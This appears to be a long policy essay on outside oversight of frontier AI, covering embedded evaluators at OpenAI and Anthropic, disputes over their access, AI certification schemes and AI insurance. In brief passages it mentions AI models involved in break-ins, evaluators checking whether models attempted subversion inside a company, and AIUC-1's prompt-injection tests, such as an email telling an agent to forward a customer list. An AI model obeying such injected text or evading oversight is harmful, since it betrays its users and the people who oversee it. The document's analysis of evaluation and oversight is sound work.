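Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, and that seems right, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for the people who train the models. METR can choose what to look for and how, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results).

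Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI can refuse. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The most worrying of Transluce's terms is that it may publish only what it learns about released models, although it will have access to at least one internal-only model. If Transluce had studied the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in under these terms and seen the danger, it could have told OpenAI and the board committee, which will get the full report. But it could not have published the result, even though the people at risk were outside the company.

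*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's right to ask for this delay is easier to justify when an assessor has found a working way around a safeguard, because waiting for the repair protects everyone. If the assessor has found that the company skipped a test, there is nothing to repair first, and the delay mainly benefits the company.

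### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Judging by the published terms, it has not done so yet. Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. By her reading, only two of the four may talk to employees. She considers those conversations important because staff tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

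Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary and the assessors are credible. He also accepts that they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, which asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator. But he notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the Accord and leaves out Altman's stronger pledge, and he suspects OpenAI is backing away from that pledge.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a small pilot, but a weaker reason to withhold the kind of access Altman had promised. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and a month earlier it gave six METR staff nearly the same tools as its own risk team.

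By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disputing even the narrower terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, said this mischaracterized the *initial* access OpenAI had in mind, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Faisal (2026) reports both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, along with a memo in which Nightingale judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo is supposed to assess.

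If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right. Records from one part of one model's training could help Apollo judge whether that part encouraged subversion, but not whether models have attempted subversion while working inside the company, which is one of the four claims. Chen may be right that OpenAI always planned to add more later. OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected" models and checkpoints, so the company could start with almost as few as it liked.

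Apollo had said beforehand that the pilot did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo went ahead after securing the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. Without that right, readers could take a report that Apollo found no subversion as evidence that it had been able to look for it. Using the right carries a risk, because Apollo was criticizing the people who will decide how much further access it gets.

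### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Apollo's agreement also restricts how it can use what employees tell it. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that nobody was reading a certain kind of safety alert in October, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation, or establish it independently, perhaps from the alert records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

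The rule has a reasonable purpose, since engineers can be wrong about matters outside their own team and an evaluator that published rumors would soon lose credibility. But it works badly if OpenAI won't confirm the fact and also controls the records that would prove it. Readers would then learn that Apollo had asked about something, but not whether it was true.

Another restriction is that OpenAI has pre-approved only certain employees to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be brought in before the discussion turns substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which helps when they know whom to ask for. The team that saw agents using the message board in May would have been good witnesses, but an outsider would first have had to know that the team had seen something.

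Staff had a recent reason to be careful. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety evaluator without following established procedures. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

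The researchers dispute this. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. He had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the investigation was unprecedented, that the company was still writing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood.

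According to the letter, the other two cases were different. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter states that he coordinated with board members and executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case had little to do with evaluators. The letter states that she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and that IT staff failed to remove her access when she asked. It also states that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking the material behind an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

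Both sides could be partly right. An employee can follow a workplace's customs and still break a written rule, especially when the rules are changing. OpenAI needs some control over what information employees share outside the company, or any researcher could decide alone what an outside body sees. But if the company's procedures were as unsettled as the letter describes, dismissal was a harsh way to clarify them. Other employees would reasonably conclude that it is safest to tell evaluators very little.

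Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. But the company signed a new agreement with METR the following month. Access was narrower than Altman had promised, although there is no public evidence that the firings were the reason. In their letter, they also asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The November protocols cover employee discussions, so people on the approved list now know more clearly what is allowed. People who are not on the list still can't start a substantive conversation without the company's knowledge.

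### What METR has found

The most informative findings so far come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026 and based on work that began before the embedded agreements. The report examines companies instead of individual models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

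METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version within those limits. It organized its assessment around six key facts, drawing on its own tests, information from the companies and published documents. Readers can check the findings on public models by running similar tests, and can look up the published documents, but they have to rely on METR's account of the internal models. They also can't tell which facts the companies withheld, or whether those facts would have changed the assessment.

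METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, independently of product launches. This would improve on pre-release testing even with the same access, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny of a powerful model by keeping it off the market.

#### Anthropic's August risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates what private access can add. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic also conceded that it might plausibly have passed a factor of two overall.

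METR also used the private figures to do its own calculation, and got a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators. METR concluded that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and Anthropic knew that its best estimate was much closer to two. METR only had to read two versions of a document and publish the difference to reveal this. No test of a model would have revealed it. Readers can now compare the wording themselves, but they can't check the 1.97 figure because the data behind the indicator are still private.

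#### The November assessment of research acceleration

On 5 November METR published a much larger study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. The study is part of METR's broader plan to get developers to share evidence about alignment, control of internal agents, and AI's acceleration of research. If AI helps build its successors, models could improve faster than outsiders can assess them.

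Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and time with researchers who could explain them. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, a date that can be used to place models that never went on sale on the same timeline as those that did. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it expected and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

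Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. If it rose by 1 point a month before and 1.9 points a month after, the speed-up would be 1.9 times.

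| Evidence | Result | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times as fast | Rates of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The interval covers errors in models' scores, but not the choice of models |
| Same index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these fit the data about equally well |
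| Anthropic staff, in informal Slack polls | About 12 times faster at their own work | Measures how productive people feel, not how fast models improve |

The assumptions about difficulty matter because they determine how much a gain on very hard tasks counts in an index compared with the same gain on easy ones. At the low end, 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up. The benchmark scores alone can't establish that progress had doubled, and METR also based its judgment on evidence that the public can't see.

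The Slack polls measure something else. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may not work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR also tried to work out what caused the increase, and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. It called this figure subjective and quite uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

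Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could mark where a redaction affected the argument but couldn't reveal the redacted material. Readers can still follow the reasoning, see how the estimate changes under different assumptions, and test released models on public benchmarks. The unreleased models are harder to check, even for METR, which neither asked for nor received the chance to run them and so had to trust the scores Anthropic supplied.

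### When secrecy is justified

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure this new access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, gave a partial answer when she argued, according to EconoTimes' account of TechCrunch's reporting, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR's November assessment supports both the case for access and the complaint that access alone is not enough. Access let METR learn far more about unreleased models than it otherwise could have, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the conclusion it reached.

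Anthropic's general reason for confidentiality is that some safety information would help malicious actors, while other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the November redactions. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

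Anthropic's reason for the redaction is a serious one in a study about dangerous acceleration, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could undermine safety. But the redaction would also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material would speed up AI research and how much is only commercially valuable. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

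Companies also have reason to worry about evaluators' security. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents justify making evaluators work on company premises and laptops, as both Anthropic and OpenAI arranged, but not denying them access to Slack once they are working that way.

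Letting a second evaluator see the same material as the first could ease the conflict. Anthropic could show the unredacted November assessment to another body that has no stake in METR's reputation and would publish only whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on a single team. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce sends the full findings to a board committee, which helps the company's own oversight but keeps the second reader inside the organization under review.

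Companies can also publish more of the data. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI released its record of how well successive base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) used the record to calculate that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Readers can redo the calculation with a different starting date, but they cannot confirm that OpenAI measured every model the same way and left none out. An embedded evaluator with the right access could check this in the company's records.

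## Certification against private standards

Certificates are meant for buyers that cannot evaluate AI products themselves. A hospital that wants an AI agent to answer patients' calls, for example, needs to know whether the product on offer is safe enough to buy, but it has no evaluators of its own, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is of little use to it. Its purchasing department can ask for a certificate and keep it on file.

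Two certificates are now common among AI vendors. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI, while AIUC-1 covers a particular *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as email or a customer database.

### ISO/IEC 42001

A joint committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The committee's members are national standards organizations, each with its own rules on who may take part. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, favor private standards but criticize this arrangement because independent experts and civil society groups have no formal way to take part directly. A group can apply for liaison status, which brings only limited voting rights. The text also costs 199 Swiss francs (about $250), even for someone who only wants to know what a certificate means.

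A company that wants the certificate hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes one large certifier's process. In Stage 1, the auditor reads the company's AI policy, its risk assessment, its choice of controls and the records of its internal audits. After an independent review of that work, the auditor returns for Stage 2 to check whether the company has put the system into practice. For example, if the policy requires a named manager to approve each new use of AI, the auditor confirms in Stage 1 that the rule exists and checks in Stage 2 whether the company follows it.

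Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, a certificate lasts three years and the certifier does a smaller audit at least once a year. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, or refuses these audits. If the company doesn't fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The American audit firm Schellman (2026) was the first certifier that the US accreditation body ANAB accredited for this standard.

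The auditor does not test any model, and the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company can therefore identify a risk that outsiders would find alarming, record it properly, decide to take it and still be certified.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. The Claude break-ins that it reported in 2026 are compatible with its certification, because a company can run its management system as the standard requires and still be surprised by a model. The coding tool Cursor holds both this certificate and AIUC-1, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies.

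### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the AIUC-1 standard. The startup launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic and that another co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR. The standard draws on existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. According to Schellman, more than 60 corporate security leaders belong to the consortium behind it. They decide whether their employers may buy an agent, so the standard probably reflects buyers' worries well, but bystanders have no obvious place in the process.

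The security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore begins by deciding which product counts as one and which of that product's tools and data flows to include. A certificate for a vendor's scheduling agent doesn't help a hospital that buys the version that can also read medical records.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the next steps, which usually take four to eight weeks. AIUC reviews the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps it fill the gaps. It then attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios. Some contain *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in text that the agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward the customer list. Others test for invented answers, leaks of private data and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an accredited auditor chosen by the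 vendor examines the evidence and writes a report. AIUC issues the certificate and also sells insurance that depends on it.

Before the final audit, vendors can repair the faults that testers find, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. This makes the product safer, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell an agent that passed easily from one that needed weeks of repairs.

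Testing covers only part of the standard. According to a list of the controls by CompliancePoint, a consultancy, outsiders must test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its job, false statements and unauthorized use of tools. Other controls require paperwork, such as a plan for responding to a data breach, a record of who approved each major change, and a list of the laws that apply. To prevent misuse for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm, the company must "implement or document" guardrails, so an auditor could accept a document where a test would be more informative. The certificate is therefore weakest on the dangers that frontier evaluators study most. This may be tolerable for a scheduling agent, whose vendor relies on the maker of the underlying model to deal with such dangers. But AIUC-1 requires only that the vendor have a process for checking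 its model supplier, so the hospital depends on a frontier company that it has no contract with.

Testing can't rule out failures even in the risk categories it covers. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if spread evenly. Even if the agents had passed every test, and the tests were independent, the failure rate in any one category could still be as high as about 0.7% at 95% confidence. A call center that handles 10,000 conversations a day could then have up to about 70 failures a day in that category.

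The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the quarterly tests continue. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Besides ElevenLabs and Cursor, the holders include Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to auditors, and the accounting software company BlackLine, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). These certificates all cover products that customers use, not the development of a frontier model.

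| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it attests | Within a stated scope, the organization had a working system for managing AI risks when the certifier last audited it | A particular agent met the standard's requirements, including a set of outside tests, at its annual audit |
| What it does not attest | That any model or product is safe, or that the risks the company accepts are reasonable | That the vendor's other agents are safe, that the underlying model is, or that the agent on sale today is the one AIUC tested |

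AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas ISO certifiers need the approval of an accreditation body that did not write the standard. AIUC's approach may be changing. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the security report that software buyers routinely demand. Its involvement would add more if it could discipline a careless AIUC-1 auditor than if it only endorsed the certification.

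### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that critics of private standards compare them with an imaginary regulator that is expert, fast and democratic all at once. They don't claim that private standards are ideal, but they say the real alternative is existing government regulation. Government regulators have trouble hiring because private employers pay new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. They are also slow. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a single purpose, and then had to overhaul the draft when ChatGPT appeared.

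They also think mistakes in private standards are easier to correct. A bad legal rule binds everybody until someone amends it, while companies can abandon a bad voluntary standard. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect computers to local networks, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed, and buyers and manufacturers switched to it without any official having to choose. Unlike a national law, a private standard can also apply in every country at once.

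Companies might ignore a voluntary standard, or take part only in the bodies that write lenient ones. Mueller and Yoo argue that companies fear regulation and will accept demanding standards to avoid it. They also expect a public backlash against any company that picks a weak standard over a stronger one with wider support. Existing law gives companies another reason to comply, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent can treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. I think the legal argument would be the best of these, except that a standard must be widely accepted before it carries weight in court.

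The backlash argument is weaker, since it assumes that the public can tell a lenient standard from a strict one.

The internet precedents that Mueller and Yoo cite are good evidence that private experts can write sound technical standards, but much weaker evidence that companies will adopt costly ones for other people's safety. A laptop maker that ignored Wi-Fi would have a laptop that couldn't connect to wireless networks, while a vendor that ignores a safety standard may have a cheaper product that works just as well on the day of sale. Mueller and Yoo concede this for standards against bias, which cost money to meet and may bring no quick return.

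Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is a closer precedent. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with the backing of insurers, who were paying for fires that the new electrical equipment caused. UL tests a sample of a product against a published standard, lets the manufacturer use its mark, and inspects the factory to check that later units match the sample. Kvist places AIUC in this tradition, according to Goldman, and compares its work to independent crash tests for cars.

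UL shows that a private body can test honestly for decades when its backers lose money from bad products. But electrical codes and American workplace safety rules came to require certified equipment in many settings, so a manufacturer that skipped the test could lose much of its market.

### Certifying a product that keeps changing

A laboratory can test a few toasters and draw conclusions about a million, because the factory makes them all to one design and they work the same way each time. An agent can change overnight, and its underlying model often comes from another company, which may replace it on its own schedule. Even an unchanged agent can give different answers to the same question, since most models choose their words partly at random. Sigman adds that a one-time risk assessment isn't enough because an agent's behavior depends on the context, the tools available and the responses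 of other systems. The hospital's agent might handle thousands of test calls about appointments and then give bad advice to a confused patient who asks about a dose.

Testing AI also differs from testing for electrical faults because attackers can study the test procedure. Once they know which tricks a certifier tries, they have reason to look for others.

AIUC-1's quarterly tests serve the same purpose as UL's factory inspections, but a vendor that updates its agent every week will release about a dozen versions between tests. In the interim, the standard requires the vendor to test internally before any change that needs formal review, but the vendor decides which changes need it. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when conditions change. This would be stricter, but a certificate that lapsed every week would be useless to a buyer. A sensible compromise would be to require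 a new outside test whenever the vendor changes the underlying model or gives the agent a powerful new tool, and to leave small changes to the vendor.

Standards can also be set too early. Mueller and Yoo recall that in the 1980s ISO planned an elaborate set of network standards in advance, with the support of many governments. Those standards lost to the simpler internet protocols, whose designers approved a standard only after seeing working versions. Mueller and Yoo warn that a premature standard can give an illusion of safety. Their warning is a problem for their own case, because AI products are already on sale and buyers want certificates before anyone knows which tests predict real failures.

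### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

Even a sound standard can produce misleading certificates if it mainly attracts risky companies. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of the riskiest parties to be the most eager to buy insurance or certificates. A vendor with a spotless reputation may not bother to get certified, while one that customers have reason to distrust could gain a lot from it.

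*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) measured adverse selection in the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had endorsed such programs in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

To measure how sites behaved, which neither visitors nor TRUSTe could easily see, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs offered by the sites on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared sites with and without seals among roughly half a million of the web's most visited sites.

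| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The link remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. The link also seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4% because the full membership list is larger than the group in his main comparison. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed they had behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested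 them.

TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward led it to require any change from a member. BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail. Its seal looks better in the table, but with only three bad sites, the difference isn't statistically significant. Its stricter approach was slow. When Edelman wrote, BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

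TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of Edelman's four examples had left the program and that a third was on its member list by mistake. Edelman had acknowledged that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe used different criteria. For example, a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. His study is therefore poor evidence that TRUSTe misapplied its rules, but much better evidence that the seal didn't mean what visitors thought it meant, which matters more to a buyer.

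The FTC (2015) later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done most of its reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Mueller and Yoo want government to hold companies to the standards they claim to follow, as the FTC did here, though that took years.

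Edelman suggests that buyers are slow to recognize a worthless seal, so a certifier that starts with respectable members can benefit from their reputation long after it has admitted worse ones. The same could happen with AI certificates, whose early holders include well-known companies.

### How strict the check must be

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms are careless. Half of the careless firms apply for a certificate, but only a quarter of the careful ones do. The certifier catches 30% of the careless applicants and passes all the careful ones.

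- Careless firms certified: 200 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 70
- Careful firms certified: 800 × 0.25 = 200

About 26% of certified firms (70 of 270) are careless, compared with 20% of all firms and 18% of uncertified firms (130 of 730). A buyer who trusted the certificate would do worse than one who picked a firm at random, even though the certifier rejected 30 careless firms and no careful ones.

Edelman derives the condition for a certificate to be good news: careful firms must be more likely to have one than careless firms are. Here a careful firm has a 25% chance. If the certifier catches a share *c* of careless applicants, a careless firm's chance is 0.5 × (1 − *c*), so the condition is

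0.25 > 0.5 × (1 − *c*), which gives *c* > 0.5

| Careless applicants caught | Careless firms among the certified |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% (no information) |
| 80% | 9% |
| 95% | 2% |

A certificate is favorable evidence for a buyer only if the certifier catches more than half of the careless applicants. To halve the buyer's risk, the certifier must catch nearly 80% of them. If it also wrongly rejected a tenth of the careful applicants, the 50% threshold would rise to 55%.

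Getting more of the careful firms to apply works as well as a stricter test. If half of them applied, as half of the careless firms do, the original 30% check would bring the careless share down to 15%. Large customers can bring this about by buying only from certified vendors, since careful vendors then have to apply too.

The example also leaves out the best argument for AIUC-1's practice of helping vendors before testing them, which is that preparing for the audit can make careless firms careful. If it did so for half of the 70 careless firms, only 13% of certified firms would still be careless. This assumes the improvement is real, and a vendor in a hurry may fix only what the tests cover.

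Researchers could check which of these effects is stronger by using Edelman's method. Many certified agents talk to the public, so a tester could try the same questions and attacks on them and on uncertified rivals, then compare the failure rates. ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder to study this way, because outsiders can't see how well a company manages its risks until something goes wrong.

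## Insurance as a check on AI risk

Unlike a certifier, which keeps its fee even if it passes a careless company, an insurer may have to pay for the damage such a company causes, so it has a financial reason to find out how the company behaves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) argues that insurers would therefore hire evaluators and auditors, use the results to turn away reckless customers, and spread good practice among the rest. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells insurance tied to its own certificate, but his co-authors include people from established insurers, universities and AI companies.

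### How an insurer can discipline a customer

An insurer first decides whether to accept a customer and on what terms, a step called *underwriting*. If a hospital wants cover for an AI agent that answers patients' calls, the underwriter might ask whether the agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, and how often a person steps in. Trout and colleagues would also ask who manages AI risk at the hospital, what powers that person has, and whether they know basic precautions such as the "rule of two". This rule allows an agent to do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted material, see private data, and send messages outside the organization or make important changes within it. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can open patients' records should not also be able to send email.

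Customers often answer such questions wrongly, through misunderstanding or dishonesty, so the insurer may also want an audit or a test. It can then charge a risky customer more, attach conditions to the policy, or refuse to sell one. A condition might require the hospital to log everything the agent does and have the agent retested every quarter. Refusal hurts most when others require the customer to be insured, as many businesses require of their suppliers.

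Fire insurers already charge property owners less in communities with better fire protection scores. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies American insurers with ratings and standard policy wording, scores each community from 0 to 105.5, based on such things as its water supply and the fire department's equipment. Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

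A simple premium is the expected loss plus a *loading*, which covers the insurer's costs, its profit and the risk of an unusually bad year:

premium = (amount of use × chance of a claim per use × average cost of a claim) + loading

Suppose the hospital's agent handles 200,000 calls a year, one call in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The insurer expects two claims a year, costing $100,000 in total. With a 40% loading, the premium is $140,000.

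Suppose the hospital could halve the number of claims by passing every question about medicine doses to a nurse, at a cost of $40,000 a year. An insurer that could confirm this might halve the premium to $70,000, leaving the hospital $30,000 better off. If the insurer can't tell whether nurses really get the calls, it has no reason to offer a discount, and the safeguard would leave the hospital $40,000 worse off. For a fully insured customer, a safeguard saves money only if the insurer can observe it and the discount is larger than the cost.

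Without insurance, the hospital would have avoided $50,000 in expected losses by spending $40,000 on the safeguard. If an insurer covers those losses but can't observe the safeguard, the hospital loses that reason to pay for it. This is *moral hazard*, taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay the first part of each loss.

According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineers' inspections. But a 25% discount would save the hospital only $35,000, which is less than the nurses cost.

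The insurer also has to estimate the chance of a claim. Insurers usually work from past claims, but AI agents change so fast that old claims may involve products nobody uses any more. Trout and colleagues propose testing the agents instead, with ordinary tests to estimate how often an agent fails and organized attacks to find out how bad a failure could be.

Rare, expensive failures remain hard to price. Even after 10,000 test calls without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the insurer would face 60 claims a year totaling $3 million, 30 times the expected loss in the example. If it charged enough to cover that loss, it would lose the customer to a competitor, but it would be guessing if it set the premium for the best case.

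### Why AI is hard to insure

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. They include whether losses happen at random, whether insurers can charge enough to cover them, and whether the law allows the insurance. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) apply the criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an international association of insurance companies.

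Generative AI fails three criteria for insurability: the maximum possible loss is too large, the average loss is too large, and customers know much more about their own risks than insurers do. The Geneva Association (2026) names the same three in its summary. Loss frequency is a lesser problem because Jia and colleagues expect enough claims in the medium term to make estimates possible.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, wrongly lists loss frequency instead of average loss in its key judgments, although its detailed discussion matches the Geneva Association's. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government-licensed private verifiers, funded the report.

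To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost when its chatbot invented a refund policy with the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. But these cases have little in common. An insurer could reasonably price bad customer service and copyright claims separately, using past claims against human employees to help set both prices.

CSIS considers the most fundamental problem to be that insurers know less about the risks than their customers do. That is surely true for oversight, because an insurer that can't see how a customer uses AI can't reward safe use. The knowledge gap can also cause adverse selection, in which riskier firms are more likely to buy insurance. A Geneva Association survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries found the most demand among firms that used generative AI often or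 had already suffered severe failures. Some of these firms may be careless, but heavy users also have more to insure.

### What insurers covered in 2026

Most business insurance still neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, this "silent" cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that much of it is in cyber insurance, general liability insurance, and policies that protect technology firms and company directors. Insurers never priced this risk, and customers may learn only after an accident whether they are covered.

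Insurers have responded with *exclusions*, clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy's coverage. The Insurance Services Office's standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. By August, more than 60 insurance groups had filed to exclude AI, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests reported in April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose coverage for a lawsuit just because the complaint mentions AI.

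These are counts of permissions, which insurers may never use. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. The Insurance Services Office was also drafting exclusions for AI agents in July.

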